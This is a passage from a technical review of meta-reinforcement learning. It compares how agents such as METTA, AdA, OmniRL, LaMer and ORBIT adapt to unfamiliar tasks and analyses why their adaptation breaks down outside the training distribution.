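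By contrast, on the ML1 family of pushing a puck to a hidden goal, the version without updates succeeded far less often than the full agent in the first episode, when there were no earlier summaries to use. It improved over the trial but was still behind after 25 episodes. Najar and colleagues attribute the difference to the goal being visible in ML10, where the agent mainly has to identify the family, which is easy once it has learned to tell families apart.

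This result weakens one of their explanations. They suggest that METTA generalises to new families much better than RL² because its memory keeps learning during the episode, while a recurrent network only carries a hidden state forward. If switching off that learning makes little difference on ML10, the learning can't be the main reason for METTA's lead there.

In another experiment, they replaced the within-episode memory with a GRU, a standard recurrent network. The agent learned the training families well but did substantially worse on the new ones. This adds to the puzzle, because an agent that could remember the current episode did worse on new families than one that could not. The GRU's hidden state may have overfitted to the training families. A version with a linear transformer, which also accumulates information from step to step, did much better than the GRU, so memory within an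 episode is not harmful in general.

A version of METTA trained without the summaries of earlier episodes stayed at around 30% on the new ML10 families, while the full agent exceeded 50%. The summaries therefore appear to add about 20 points or more.

These experiments suggest that more than half of METTA's success on ML10 comes from skills that work without any information from earlier episodes, and a smaller part from adaptation across episodes. This split is approximate, because the summaries may also have helped the agent in some other way during meta-training, as recurrent networks sometimes do even when there is nothing to remember. The seven rival agents did not include a policy without memory, which would have given a clearer estimate of how well an agent can perform with transferred skills alone.

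Najar and colleagues did not repeat the test without memory updates on ML45, so the experiments also do not show how much of METTA's success on that benchmark comes from skill and how much from adaptation.

### An exact way to infer the task

Among inference-based agents, PEARL has done badly on Meta-World from the start. You and Kurniawati (2025), in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models*, identify a flaw in its inference that may contribute. PEARL multiplies together one bell curve for each transition. According to Bayes' rule, if the transitions are independent given the task, the correct estimate after N transitions is

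$$p(z \mid c_1, \dots, c_N) \;\propto\; p(z)^{1-N} \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(z \mid c_n) \;=\; \prod_{n=1}^{N} \left[ p(z)^{\frac{1}{N} - 1} \, p(z \mid c_n) \right]$$

where p(z) is the estimate before any experience. The first factor is needed because each p(z | c_n) already includes p(z), which should count only once. The right-hand side shows what PEARL's encoder would have to output for each transition, and that output depends on N. But the encoder reads one transition at a time and does not know how many others there are. The correct output for the same transition therefore changes as more data arrives, which makes it a difficult target to learn.

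You and Kurniawati's agent, GLiBRL, avoids the problem by making the uncertain part of its model linear. In simplified form, it predicts rewards as

$$r_t = \phi(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})^{\top} w + \text{noise}$$

Here φ is a neural network that meta-training fits to all the tasks, and w is a short list of numbers specific to the current task. The agent predicts the next state in a similar way. Because the prediction is linear in w, the agent can use an exact formula to update the distribution over w and the uncertainty about the size of the noise after every step. During meta-testing, the agent keeps φ fixed, applies this formula and passes the mean of the distribution to the policy.

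In tests by You and Kurniawati, GLiBRL had the best overall results on new Meta-World tasks among nine agents, including RL², PEARL, VariBAD, MAML, AMAGO, TrMRL and ECET. The tests were "zero-shot", which normally means that agents get no practice episodes on the new task. Zero-shot tests favour agents that infer the task quickly or have skills that transfer directly, and they don't measure improvement over a longer trial.

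New families remain difficult even with exact inference. The formula is exact only if the new task's rewards and physics are linear in the features φ, which were learned to suit the training families. If pulling a lever depends on something that φ does not represent, no value of w will describe it correctly. PEARL's flaw affects familiar tasks as much as new ones, so it could help explain PEARL's low training scores, but it is a less obvious explanation for any additional loss on new families.

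Neither You and Kurniawati nor Najar and colleagues compared GLiBRL with METTA, so it is unknown which does better on new task families under the same conditions.

### AMAGO-2 and learning from demonstrations

AMAGO-2, a 2024 successor to AMAGO, is a transformer agent that trains with classification losses. Its developers tested it on ML45, but Najar and colleagues compared METTA only with the original AMAGO, so their results do not show how METTA compares with AMAGO-2. A direct comparison should be feasible because UT Austin RPL's *amago.envs.builtin.metaworld_ml* documents code for running AMAGO agents in all three settings, with several attempts at each task.

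*Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) presents DAMI, which gives the agent more help by training it through imitation rather than rewards, then fine-tuning its weights on a few examples from each new family. DAMI succeeded in 87.2% of attempts on the ML10 training families and 56.8% on the new ones, a retained share of 65%. On ML45 it succeeded in 79.1% and 37.5%, a retained share of 47%. The best rival method scored 48.9% on the new ML10 families and matched DAMI's 37.5% on the new ML45 families.

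DAMI's success rate fell by about half on the new ML45 task families, even though it could change its weights and learn from examples. METTA scored higher on those families without any examples, changing only the weights of its within-episode memory. This is surprising if both agents took the same test. Differences in what the agents observe, such as whether they see the goal's coordinates, could matter as much as differences in how they learn.

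## Do agents carry what they learned to new games and generated worlds?

The Meta-World families all share one robot arm and one table. Other experiments change much more, such as the rules and controls of a video game, or the laws of a generated world that the agent has to discover. In a large comparison from 2022, agents with fixed weights did not improve with experience on new games and tasks, while an ordinary agent that kept training did. Later agents have transferred better, and one language-model agent kept about 70% of its success rate on new kinds of household task. However, several well-known tests draw their "new" worlds from the same generator as the training worlds, so they measure interpolation.

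### Meta-reinforcement learning against fine-tuning

Zhao, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, asked whether meta-reinforcement learning is worth its extra complexity when test tasks differ in kind from training tasks. They trained one policy on all the training tasks at once (multi-task pretraining), fine-tuned it on each new task with the same algorithm, and compared this simpler approach with RL², PEARL and Reptile. Reptile is a simpler relative of MAML that takes a few gradient steps on one task and then moves its starting weights part of the way towards the resulting weights.

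All the agents learned from images, on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Training tasks | Test tasks | Meta-trained agents | Experience on each test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen (the game Coinrun) | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels | 20 new levels | Reptile, RL² | 2 million steps |
| RLBench (robot arm) | 10 tasks | 1 new task, in five different splits | Reptile, PEARL | 0, 1 or 2 demonstrations, then practice |
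| Atari | Up to 10 games | 5 new games | Reptile, PEARL | 100,000 steps |

No benchmark tested both RL² and PEARL, because RL² learns only from fresh experience and PEARL needs an algorithm that reuses stored data.

In **Coinrun**, the player avoids obstacles to reach a gold coin worth 10 points. The fine-tuned multi-task agent learned the new levels fastest and finished with the highest scores, whatever the number of training levels. Reptile improved less, and RL² did not improve at all. RL² had learned its training levels as well as the multi-task agent when there were 10,000 of them (an average reward of 7.8 against 7.5), but much worse when there were 100 (4.7 against 9.7). The same program generates the training and test levels, so RL² failed to improve even within the training distribution.

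**RLBench** gives a reward only when the robot arm completes the task. The agents had five demonstrations of each training task. Without demonstrations of the new task, the fine-tuned multi-task agent did about as well as Reptile and much better than PEARL or an agent trained from scratch. Demonstrations of the new task helped the agent trained from scratch more than the two fine-tuned agents, which already had useful skills.

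Zhao and colleagues also measured how well the multi-task agent did on each new task before any fine-tuning.

| New task | Success on the ten training tasks | Success on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Push a button | 61% | 63% |
| Pick up a cup | 67% | 36% |
| Turn on a lamp | 69% | 3% |
| Take the lid off a saucepan | 65% | 0% |
| Pick up and lift a block | 65% | 0% |

The agent kept 32% of its success rate on average, but almost all of that came from two tasks. As on Meta-World, the average depends mostly on which tasks are in the test set.

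Atari games have very little in common, and no form of pretraining reliably beat training from scratch on the new game. After training on ten games, Reptile had a clear advantage on Assault, but on Ms Pacman and Beam Rider it did worse than an agent trained from scratch. PEARL did not improve during its 100,000 steps. Pretraining lasted only a million steps on Atari, compared with 100 million on Coinrun, so the agents may have had little to transfer.

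### Was the comparison fair to agents with fixed weights?

RL² and PEARL are meant to adapt within a few episodes, but here they were fine-tuned for two million steps. The final scores are therefore more useful to someone who can train that long on each new task than to someone whose robot has to adapt within minutes. A smaller budget would not have improved PEARL's result, though. On RLBench it started at about the same level as the multi-task agent and stayed there, so its adaptation gain was close to zero throughout fine-tuning.

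The choice of tasks is a stronger objection. Zhao and colleagues deliberately used tasks that an agent can tell apart from a single image, such as Pong and Breakout. PEARL therefore had no hidden task to infer during meta-training and little to gain from learning a useful context, which Zhao and colleagues suggest is the likely reason it failed. When they trained PEARL on buttons of ten colours and tested it on five other colours, it did adapt without changing its weights, although every agent could already push the new buttons on the first attempt.

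After fine-tuning on three of the new games, the Atari version of PEARL did about as well as the fine-tuned multi-task and Reptile agents. PEARL's pretraining had been no worse than theirs, but it could not learn the skills a new game needed while its weights were fixed.

The study is therefore good evidence that inferring the task can't replace further training when a new task requires new skills. It is less relevant to tasks where the agent already has the skills but must discover a hidden rule.

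### Alchemy: hidden rules from a familiar generator

DeepMind built a game around hidden rules. In *Alchemy*, Wang, King and colleagues (2021) put the agent at a table with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Dipping a stone in a potion can change its size, colour or shape, and with them its value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The agent scores when it drops a stone into the cauldron. The effects of the potions make up a "chemistry", which stays the same for a trial of ten one-minute episodes and then changes. (DeepMind's papers use "trial" and "episode" the other way round.)

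Some rules hold in every chemistry. Potions come in three pairs with opposite effects, so if the red potion makes stones larger, the green one makes them smaller. Each potion also changes stones in only one direction. An agent that has learned these rules needs only a few experiments to work out the rest.

Wang, King and colleagues calculated the score of a very good player, an "ideal observer" that tracks every chemistry consistent with its observations so far and plans the best actions for the rest of the episode. Their low reference point is a random heuristic that dips stones in random potions until they are worth 15 points. The last column shows scores normalised between these two.

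| Agent | Score per trial | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Random heuristic | 145.7 | 0% |
| IMPALA (recurrent network) | 140.2 | −4% |
| VMPO (transformer) | 156.2 | 8% |
| VMPO, symbolic version of the game | 155.4 | 7% |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 | 100% |

The symbolic version replaces the images with a list of the stones and potions and lets the agent choose a stone and a container directly. The VMPO agent did no better on this version, so seeing and moving were not its main problem.

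The VMPO agent failed to use the evidence its own actions produced. By the end of a trial, it had tried enough potions to reveal most of the chemistry. The ideal observer used fewer potions in the tenth episode than in the first because it had learned their effects by then, but the VMPO agent used just as many. It also ignored the pairing of potions. Wang, King and colleagues found that its choices matched those of a model player that had no information about the pairs better than those of one that did.

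Given the true chemistry as an extra input, the agent scored almost as well as the ideal observer in the symbolic game, so it could use the information but had not learned to infer it. When training also required it to predict features of the stones and potions, the symbolic agent came close to the ideal observer without any extra information at meta-testing, which shows that the network was capable of a better strategy than it had first learned. Similarly, the RL² network on 50-armed bandits could carry out a good strategy that reinforcement learning had failed to find.

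Alchemy's test trials come from the training distribution, so its results don't measure how much performance drops outside it. The game has 167,424 possible chemistries, and the agents trained on 4.44 million trials, an average of about 27 per chemistry. The results show that an agent can train on a very varied set of tasks without learning to adapt even to tasks from that set.

### AdA and a space of 10⁴⁰ tasks

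Two years later, a much larger DeepMind agent did learn to adapt in a world with hidden rules. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) introduced AdA, an RL²-style agent with a transformer as its memory. AdA acts in XLand, a 3D world of coloured cubes, spheres, pyramids and walls. Its goal might be to hold a black cube when the world contains none.

To make one, it has to trigger production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a purple cube, and a list of objects that replace the ones in the condition. The task generator works as follows:

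1. It picks a goal.
2. It adds between one and four rules that the agent must trigger in order to produce the objects in the goal.
3. It adds distractor objects and dead-end rules, which can destroy something the agent needs.
4. It hides some or all of the rules from the agent.

The generator can produce at least 10⁴⁰ tasks, from which the team drew a pool of 25 billion. During meta-training, an automatic curriculum picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. Each trial had one to six episodes, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The main single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps, which took about five weeks, including the time to train a smaller teacher network.

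**Repeated attempts.** The team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the generator and compared its last-episode scores across trials with different numbers of episodes. To make scores comparable across tasks, they divided each one by the score of a copy of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. More episodes led to better scores on over 80% of the tasks, with the largest improvement between one episode and two. In its first episode, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single episodes, so learning to adapt had not lowered its first-episode performance.

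AdA also improved with practice on 30 single-player tasks that the team wrote by hand. One hundred people played the same tasks after a training course, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs over the first few episodes. People had some trouble with lag in the game, so comparing how fast scores improved is safer than comparing the scores themselves.

**Model size and number of tasks.** Among transformers with 6 million to 265 million parameters, larger ones scored higher on new tasks. Size helped most in longer trials and on the tasks where AdA was weakest. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than training on 200 million, and the larger of the two models tested benefited more from the bigger pool. Without a smaller teacher network to imitate early in training, however, the 265-million-parameter model did worse than one with 23 million. A plain recurrent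 network hardly adapted on these tasks. The team generally ran each of these comparisons once because it had found little variation between runs.

### Which of AdA's tests were outside its training distribution?

The 1,000 generated tests fell within the training distribution. The same generator produced them and the training games, though the team made sure that no test had exactly the same goals and rules as a training game. Results on these tests therefore measure how model size and pool size affect interpolation, though across an enormous space.

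The hand-written tasks are harder to classify because they use the same objects, goals and kinds of rule as the generated ones, and mostly differ in how they combine them. In one, called "Push, don't lift", hidden rules destroy objects when the player lifts them, although almost all training tasks require lifting. In another, the player has to use one object as a tool to move a second. People could solve this tool task, but AdA could not. The Adaptive Agents Team describes the situation in this task as extremely rare in XLand, but does not say that the generator could never produce it. One failure is not enough to measure a drop in performance, but it fits the idea that AdA's abilities depend on what its generator commonly produces.

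Trial length is a clearer case of extrapolation. AdA trained on trials of at most six episodes and still improved when it had eight or 13. It stopped improving beyond 13 until the team retrained it with trials of up to 24.

AdA could also learn from demonstrations, although it had never trained on them. In one test, an expert agent controlled AdA's body for the first episode while AdA received the observations. AdA did better in the following episodes than it did without a demonstration, but it still fell short of the expert's score. Demonstrations by people could not make up for the limits of AdA's training tasks.

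XLand-MiniGrid, a lighter set of environments modelled on XLand, and *XLand-100B* (2024), a large dataset of agents' experience, have since let researchers study generated tasks with less computing power.

### Learning in random worlds

AdA is an early example of what researchers now usually call in-context reinforcement learning. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) uses the term for sequence models that adapt with fixed weights, as memory-based agents do. Here "context" means the past interactions the model takes as input, not the task estimate used in PEARL or VariBAD.

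XLand's tasks still share a body, a set of objects and a physics engine. In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) removed nearly all of this shared structure. Their generator, AnyMDP, creates each world as a table of random numbers. For every state and action, the table gives the probabilities of the next states and the average reward. The generator also makes it hard for an agent acting at random to reach valuable states, because many worlds would otherwise be too easy.

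The agent, OmniRL, learns by imitation during meta-training. Because each world's table is known, a standard algorithm can calculate the best action in every state. Other players, from experts to short-sighted ones, act in the world, and OmniRL learns to predict the best action at each step of their histories. It trained on 512,000 histories of 12,000 steps each, from worlds with 16 to 128 states and five actions. At meta-testing, it reads a history of its own actions instead.

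Wang, Shao and colleagues then tested it on new random worlds and on small standard problems absent from training. The problems included FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid with holes in the ice, and DarkRoom, where it searches for an invisible goal. A score of 0% matches random play, and 100% matches the best possible policy. The comparison agent uses a form of Q-learning, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, with settings tuned for the test tasks.

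| Test task | OmniRL score | Episodes needed | Q-learning score | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random world, 16 states | 95% | 29 | 92% | 4,700 |
| New random world, 128 states | 80% | 100 | 73% | 6,900 |
| FrozenLake, no slipping | 100% | 35 | 95% | 3,700 |
| FrozenLake, slippery ice | 80% | 245 | 96% | 10,000 |
| DarkRoom, 10 × 10 | 92% | 100 | 89% | 1,700 |
| Pendulum, normal gravity | 73% | 165 | 90% | 10,000 |
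| Switch2, two players | 80% | 100 | 98% | 110 |

OmniRL averaged 89% over the four sizes of random world it had trained on and 90% over the ten standard problems (counting each size of DarkRoom and each strength of gravity separately). Its retained share was therefore about 100%, far above most agents' share on new robot tasks. It also usually needed far fewer episodes than Q-learning, although Q-learning finished well ahead on slippery ice and the pendulum.

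This result is less surprising because problems such as FrozenLake and DarkRoom are small tables of states and actions, no larger than the random worlds in training, so OmniRL already had the right kind of inputs and controls. The scores are also probably somewhat too high, because they are the best that each agent reached within 10,000 episodes. *ICR-RL* (2025), which proposes a rival method, points out that OmniRL works only in discrete environments. OmniRL could not control the half-cheetah, whose joint positions and torques vary continuously.

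Even so, OmniRL learned general methods for exploring and exploiting an unknown table, and these methods worked on tables with quite different structure. The RLBench tasks required new movements, whereas in these problems the agent picks each action from a short list and has to learn what the choices do.

### Language models that learn from their own attempts

A language model starts with broad knowledge from pretraining on text. Recent work adds meta-reinforcement learning so that the model learns to make use of several attempts at the same task.

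In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained such an agent, LaMer, from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Each trial has up to three episodes and ends when one succeeds. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong. In the next episode, it can read this reflection and the record of the failed attempt. Rewards in later episodes also count towards the value of earlier actions, so the model gains from an early attempt that fails but reveals something useful.

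On its training games, LaMer gained much more from retries than the best agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the puzzle game MineSweeper, LaMer's success rate rose from 44% with one attempt to 74% with three, while the other agent's rose from 52% to 55%. More attempts raise any agent's chance of succeeding at least once, so the ordinary agent's 3-point gain is a rough estimate of how much retrying helps without learning from failure.

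Jiang and colleagues tested agents on new kinds of task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. They trained the agents on four kinds (placing an object, examining one under a lamp, and cleaning or heating one before placing it) and held out two (cooling an object, and placing two objects). The averages in the table give every kind of task equal weight.

| Agent | Four trained kinds | Cooling (new) | Two objects (new) | Average of new kinds | Retained share |
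|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only, no training | 60% | 43% | 21% | 32% | 54% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 83% | 58% | 36% | 47% | 57% |
| LaMer | 94% | 81% | 50% | 66% | 70% |

The model without any training on these chores also did much worse on the two held-out kinds. These are harder, so a large part of LaMer's drop from 94% to 66% is probably not a loss from leaving the training distribution. Comparing the gains from each form of training is more informative. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the success rate by 24 points on the trained kinds and 15 points on the new ones. LaMer's training added 35 points on the trained kinds and 34 on the new ones, so almost all of the benefit carried over. This comparison may overstate how well the benefit carried over, because LaMer's 94% on the trained kinds left little room for a larger gain there. LaMer also did far better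 on cooling an object, which is very similar to heating one, than on the task with two objects.

Both LaMer and the ordinary agent did worse on harder versions of the training games, which Jiang and colleagues made by adding boxes to the puzzle game Sokoban and mines to MineSweeper. LaMer stayed ahead, but its lead on MineSweeper shrank from 19 points on the standard version to 5 points at the hardest level.

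### Entirely new games

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a larger change between training and testing in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They used their method, ORBIT, to train a model on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then tested it on Maze and Mastermind. In Maze, players have to find the exit while seeing only the squares next to their own. In Mastermind, they have to guess a hidden sequence using feedback on earlier guesses.

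Each trial had three episodes, and the model received a reward only for completing a game. The comparison agent trained on the same games with ordinary reinforcement learning, one episode at a time. The table gives the success rate in the third episode for models with 8 billion parameters.

| Agent | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% |
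| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

On Mastermind, ordinary training made the model slightly worse, while training across episodes more than doubled its success rate. ORBIT's success rate also rose with each episode on both games, while the ordinary agent's did not.

On Maze, the advantage of training across episodes was smaller. After a failed first attempt, the original model visited an average of 1.6 new squares in its second, compared with 4.1 for the ordinary agent and 4.7 for ORBIT. Most of the extra exploration therefore came from training on games, rather than from training across episodes.

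Lin and colleagues did not report success rates on the five training games because agents soon come close to the maximum on games they have practised. Without those rates, readers cannot calculate what share of its success ORBIT kept on new games. If its success on the training games was near the maximum, its success rates of 55% and 59% on the new games would be a considerable drop, though the new games may also be harder.

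The test games may not be entirely new, either. Mastermind closely resembles Wordle, since in both the player deduces a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. This resemblance can't fully explain the meta-trained agent's advantage, because the ordinary agent had also practised Wordle. Any language model has probably also read about mazes and Mastermind during pretraining, so even though these games are outside the meta-training distribution, they are probably not entirely new to the model. Comparing the agents' scores with the original model's partly accounts for this prior knowledge.

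A 14-billion-parameter version of ORBIT matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger general-purpose model from OpenAI, on average across the two games. For their comparison of model sizes, however, Lin and colleagues used the training checkpoint that did best on the test games, which favours ORBIT.

The LaMer and ORBIT results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues. The ordinary agents in both comparisons kept their weights fixed at meta-testing, so neither study shows how well a model would do if fine-tuned on the new game. The tasks also differed. In a maze, an agent can learn the hidden layout in one attempt and use it in the next, and a language model already knows how to choose "left" or "right". In Ms Pacman, a new player can see the whole maze from the start but still has to learn to play.

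## Why does adaptation break down on unfamiliar tasks?

An agent with fixed weights can fail on an unfamiliar task for at least three reasons. It may misidentify the task, explore without finding the information that would identify it, or identify it correctly but have a policy that cannot use that information. All three faults can produce the same low return, so returns alone seldom show which one is responsible.

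A cheetah robot trained on target speeds up to 1.5 can fail in several ways when the target is 2.75. It can misidentify the task, for example by inferring from its rewards that the target is 0.5. If rewards come only near the target speed and the robot never runs faster than 1.5, it gets no evidence of the target, however good its inference is. Even if its context does represent a target well above 1.5, the policy never received such a value in training, so the robot may stumble. Mendonca and colleagues point out this last problem in their own agent, MIER. Even after gradient descent has fitted MIER's context to the new task, that context may be unlike any the policy trained on, so MIER also retrains the policy.

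### An experiment to tell the faults apart

Researchers could keep an agent's weights fixed and test it on the same unfamiliar task in three ways:

1. The agent gathers its own experience, as usual.
2. The agent receives experience from another agent that knows the task and behaves in ways that reveal it.
3. The researchers set the context themselves, after searching for the value that gives the highest return.

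| Main fault | Own experience | Informative experience | Best context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor exploration | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Misidentification | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Policy cannot act on the estimate | Fails | Fails | Fails |

An agent may have several faults at once, so failing all three tests shows that the policy is at fault but doesn't rule out other faults. The second test can also mislead, because another agent's experience may differ from what the encoder was trained on. The third test is hard to run on RL², because its hidden state mixes its estimate of the task with everything else it stores.

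Earlier experiments used parts of this design, and their results suggest different faults. Telling agents the hidden rules made a large difference in Alchemy, which suggests that they had misidentified those rules. On the altered hopper, telling the agent the physics made little difference, so the fault there was probably in the policy.

Some theoretical work divides the error in a similar way. Nakhaei and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error in an agent's estimates of future reward. One part of the bound comes from the agent's learned model of the world, and another from using the context in place of the task's true identity. They assume the context predicts rewards and next states nearly as well as the true identity would, but meta-training gives no reason to expect this on tasks outside the training distribution. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) argues that an agent with a separate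 context has to keep several such errors small. A policy without a separate context avoids some of them, but has to use the same network to infer the task and control the robot, which limits it when tasks vary in many ways.

### How correct inference can point the wrong way

Misidentification does not require a mistake in reasoning. As an illustration, suppose an agent considers only three target speeds, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and thinks them equally likely. The true target is 2.75. The reward is minus the error in speed, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. After running at speeds v₁, v₂, … and receiving rewards r₁, r₂, …, the agent uses Bayes' rule to give each target g the probability

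$$p(g \mid r_1, \dots, r_t) \propto \exp\left( -\sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{(r_i + |v_i - g|)^2}{2 \times 0.5^2} \right)$$

The agent first runs at 1.5 and receives −1.25, the average reward for that speed. Its predicted reward at that speed is 0 for a target of 1.5, −0.5 for a target of 1.0, and −1.0 for a target of 0.5. The last prediction is the closest, so the agent slows to 0.5, where it receives −2.25.

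| Evidence so far | Target 0.5 | Target 1.0 | Target 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| −1.25 at speed 1.5 | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Also −2.25 at speed 0.5 | 1% | 27% | 72% |

The reward gives the size of the error but not its direction. In training, a large penalty at speed 1.5 always meant that the agent was running too fast, so when the target speed is well above 1.5, the agent slows down when it should speed up.

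More experience doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent always runs at the speed it considers most likely to be the target. Whichever speed it picks, the rewards are far worse than they would be if that speed were the target, so the agent keeps finding evidence against its current guess and switching. In the long run it spends about 60% of its time at 1.5, and its average error is about 1.6. An agent that ignored its rewards and stayed at 1.5 would have an average error of 1.25.

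If the agent's list had also included 2.75, the first reward would have made 2.75 the most likely target, with a probability of 44%, compared with 39% for 0.5. The agent would have tried it next and found the right speed.

### Do trained agents have beliefs like these?

In theory, an agent that fully optimises the meta-training objective should behave just like a Bayesian. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) explains that the agent acts as if it held probabilities for the possible tasks, although its training never requires it to calculate them.

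In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained recurrent networks with Bayes-optimal agents on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks with known optimal solutions. The networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the optimum. To compare the agents' internal workings, they trained a small network to translate one agent's internal states into the other's, then checked whether the translated states produced the same outputs. The Bayes-optimal agent could reproduce the trained agent's computations well, but the reverse was not always true.

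Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the trained networks store more than they need. Estimating a coin's bias only requires counting heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads should lead to the same internal state. A recurrent network may store them as different states because training doesn't reward it for merging them.

In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) studied what RL² remembers from one episode to the next. They compared it with RL¹, an agent whose memory is cleared after every episode but which is given the task's identity from the second episode on. If RL² remembers only which task it is in, the two agents should perform alike. They did in a bandit with one winning arm, where both averaged 9.5 rewards from ten pulls, and in a corridor with a goal at one end. Each environment had only two possible tasks,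 so this is weak evidence about what RL² remembers in richer environments.

Alver and Precup use this view to explain why, in an earlier experiment, an RL² ant trained to run forwards could not run backwards. Running backwards was not among its training tasks, so the agent could not form a correct belief about it in memory. They explain RL²'s poor results in Meta-World's simplest setting the same way, but this is less convincing because that setting tests new positions within a familiar task family. By the same argument, agents like this should also fail on held-out running speeds, but they do well there.

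An agent can earn near-optimal returns without a sound internal estimate of the task. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) compared RL² with a similar agent that also learned to predict the next observation and reward, much as VariBAD does. Both agents came close to the best possible return on several bandits, but the predicting agent's internal states matched the Bayes-optimal beliefs more closely.

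They also explain that a second network can sometimes read the correct belief from an agent's memory even when the agent doesn't use that belief. For example, an untrained recurrent network keeps such a detailed trace of its inputs that a powerful enough decoder can extract the belief. Mikulik and colleagues used a stricter test, which required translating in both directions.

One of their bandit tasks separates exploration from the use of evidence. Of its first ten arms, one pays 5 and the others pay 1. An eleventh arm pays at most 1, but the amount reveals which arm pays 5. For example, a reward of 0.3 means arm 3. RL² learned to pull the informative arm first but failed to use the information consistently. The predicting agent learned the optimal strategy.

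Kuo and colleagues also changed a task after training. The agents had to choose between two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger that moved around, and could give up some reward to listen for the tiger. The hints they heard were right 70% of the time in training and 80% of the time afterward. After the change, the predicting agent averaged −15.9, close to the optimum, and RL² averaged −25.6. Leaving the training distribution does not fully explain RL²'s shortfall, because RL² had also fallen short of the optimum on the hardest version of the task, with moving tigers and less reliable hints.

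Memory can also contain assumptions about how the world works. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) trained a transformer to find rewards in grids and branching mazes from a record of earlier exploration. In new grids, it took shortcuts in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices, often through squares missing from the record. It also appeared to infer how to reverse a move it had only seen in one direction. The paper found that the network stored intermediate results in its memory while reading the record, then used them to choose actions. This method differs from the two standard kinds of reinforcement learning, which learn the value of actions from rewards or plan with a model of the world.

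These shortcuts depend on a regularity that all the training grids shared. In a world with hidden walls or one-way doors, the same assumptions could lead the agent into dead ends, and a slower algorithm with fewer assumptions might do better.

### Some agents learn not to learn

An agent may fail to adapt because meta-training never taught it to. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when a fixed habit is the best strategy. They used a bandit with a safe arm that always pays 0 and a risky arm whose average payment differs between tasks. Across tasks, that average has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation σ_p. The agent has T pulls in total, which they call its lifetime. If it explores the risky arm n times and then chooses the arm that looks better, its expected total reward is

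$$-n + (T - n)\, \mathbb{E}\left[ \mu \; p(\hat{\mu} > 0) \right]$$

where μ is the risky arm's true average and μ̂ the agent's estimate of it.

Suppose σ_p is 1 and a single pull reveals μ exactly. That pull loses 1 point on average. The risky arm is better than the safe one in only 16% of tasks, and then by about half a point, so knowing μ adds an average of 0.083 points per remaining pull. Exploring therefore raises the expected total only if the agent has at least 14 pulls. With ten pulls, the best strategy is never to try the risky arm, and an agent that has learned this strategy will not try that arm even in a new task where it yields 2 points every time.

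Real pulls are noisy, which makes learning even less worthwhile. Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp boundary between conditions where the best agent explores and conditions where it doesn't. RL² agents trained under different conditions reproduced this pattern. Close to the boundary, where exploring was slightly better, the researchers trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their starting weights. Some never pulled the risky arm, while others explored and learned. Averaging a few training runs could hide this split.

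Agents behaved similarly in a small maze with one reliable low reward and two larger rewards whose locations varied. Those with short training lifetimes walked straight to the reliable reward, while those with longer lifetimes searched for the larger ones. Agents earned less reward per step when their lifetime at meta-testing differed from the one in training, and the drop grew with the difference. Extra episodes on an unfamiliar task may therefore do little to help an agent that trained on short trials.

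### Would enough data fix the problem?

An adaptation procedure is consistent if enough data from any task leads to a good policy. The Bayesian cheetah in the illustration is inconsistent because its prior excludes a target of 2.75. RL² and VariBAD are not guaranteed to be consistent, because their weights are fixed during adaptation and the agent may be unable to represent a new task or act on its estimate of that task. Researchers usually call MAML consistent because it adapts by gradient descent, although gradient descent does not strictly guarantee a good policy in deep reinforcement learning.

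Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested whether this property matters with a large but limited amount of data. They used five kinds of transfer:

- **Navigation:** a point starts at the centre of a circle and has to find a goal on its edge. Training goals lie in one quarter of the circle and test goals in another.
- **Sparse navigation:** the same task, but with a reward only near the goal.
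- **Speed:** a cheetah trains on one range of target speeds, such as 1 to 2, and is tested on another. There are six ranges between −3 and 3, and negative speeds mean running backwards.
- **Speed to direction:** a cheetah trained on target speeds has to run as far as possible forwards or backwards.
- **Cheetah and ant:** an agent trained to run with one body has to control the other.

MAML adapted by its usual gradient steps. RL² and VariBAD adapted either in their usual way, with fixed weights, or with gradient updates to the whole agent. Xiong and colleagues then calculated a consistency score:

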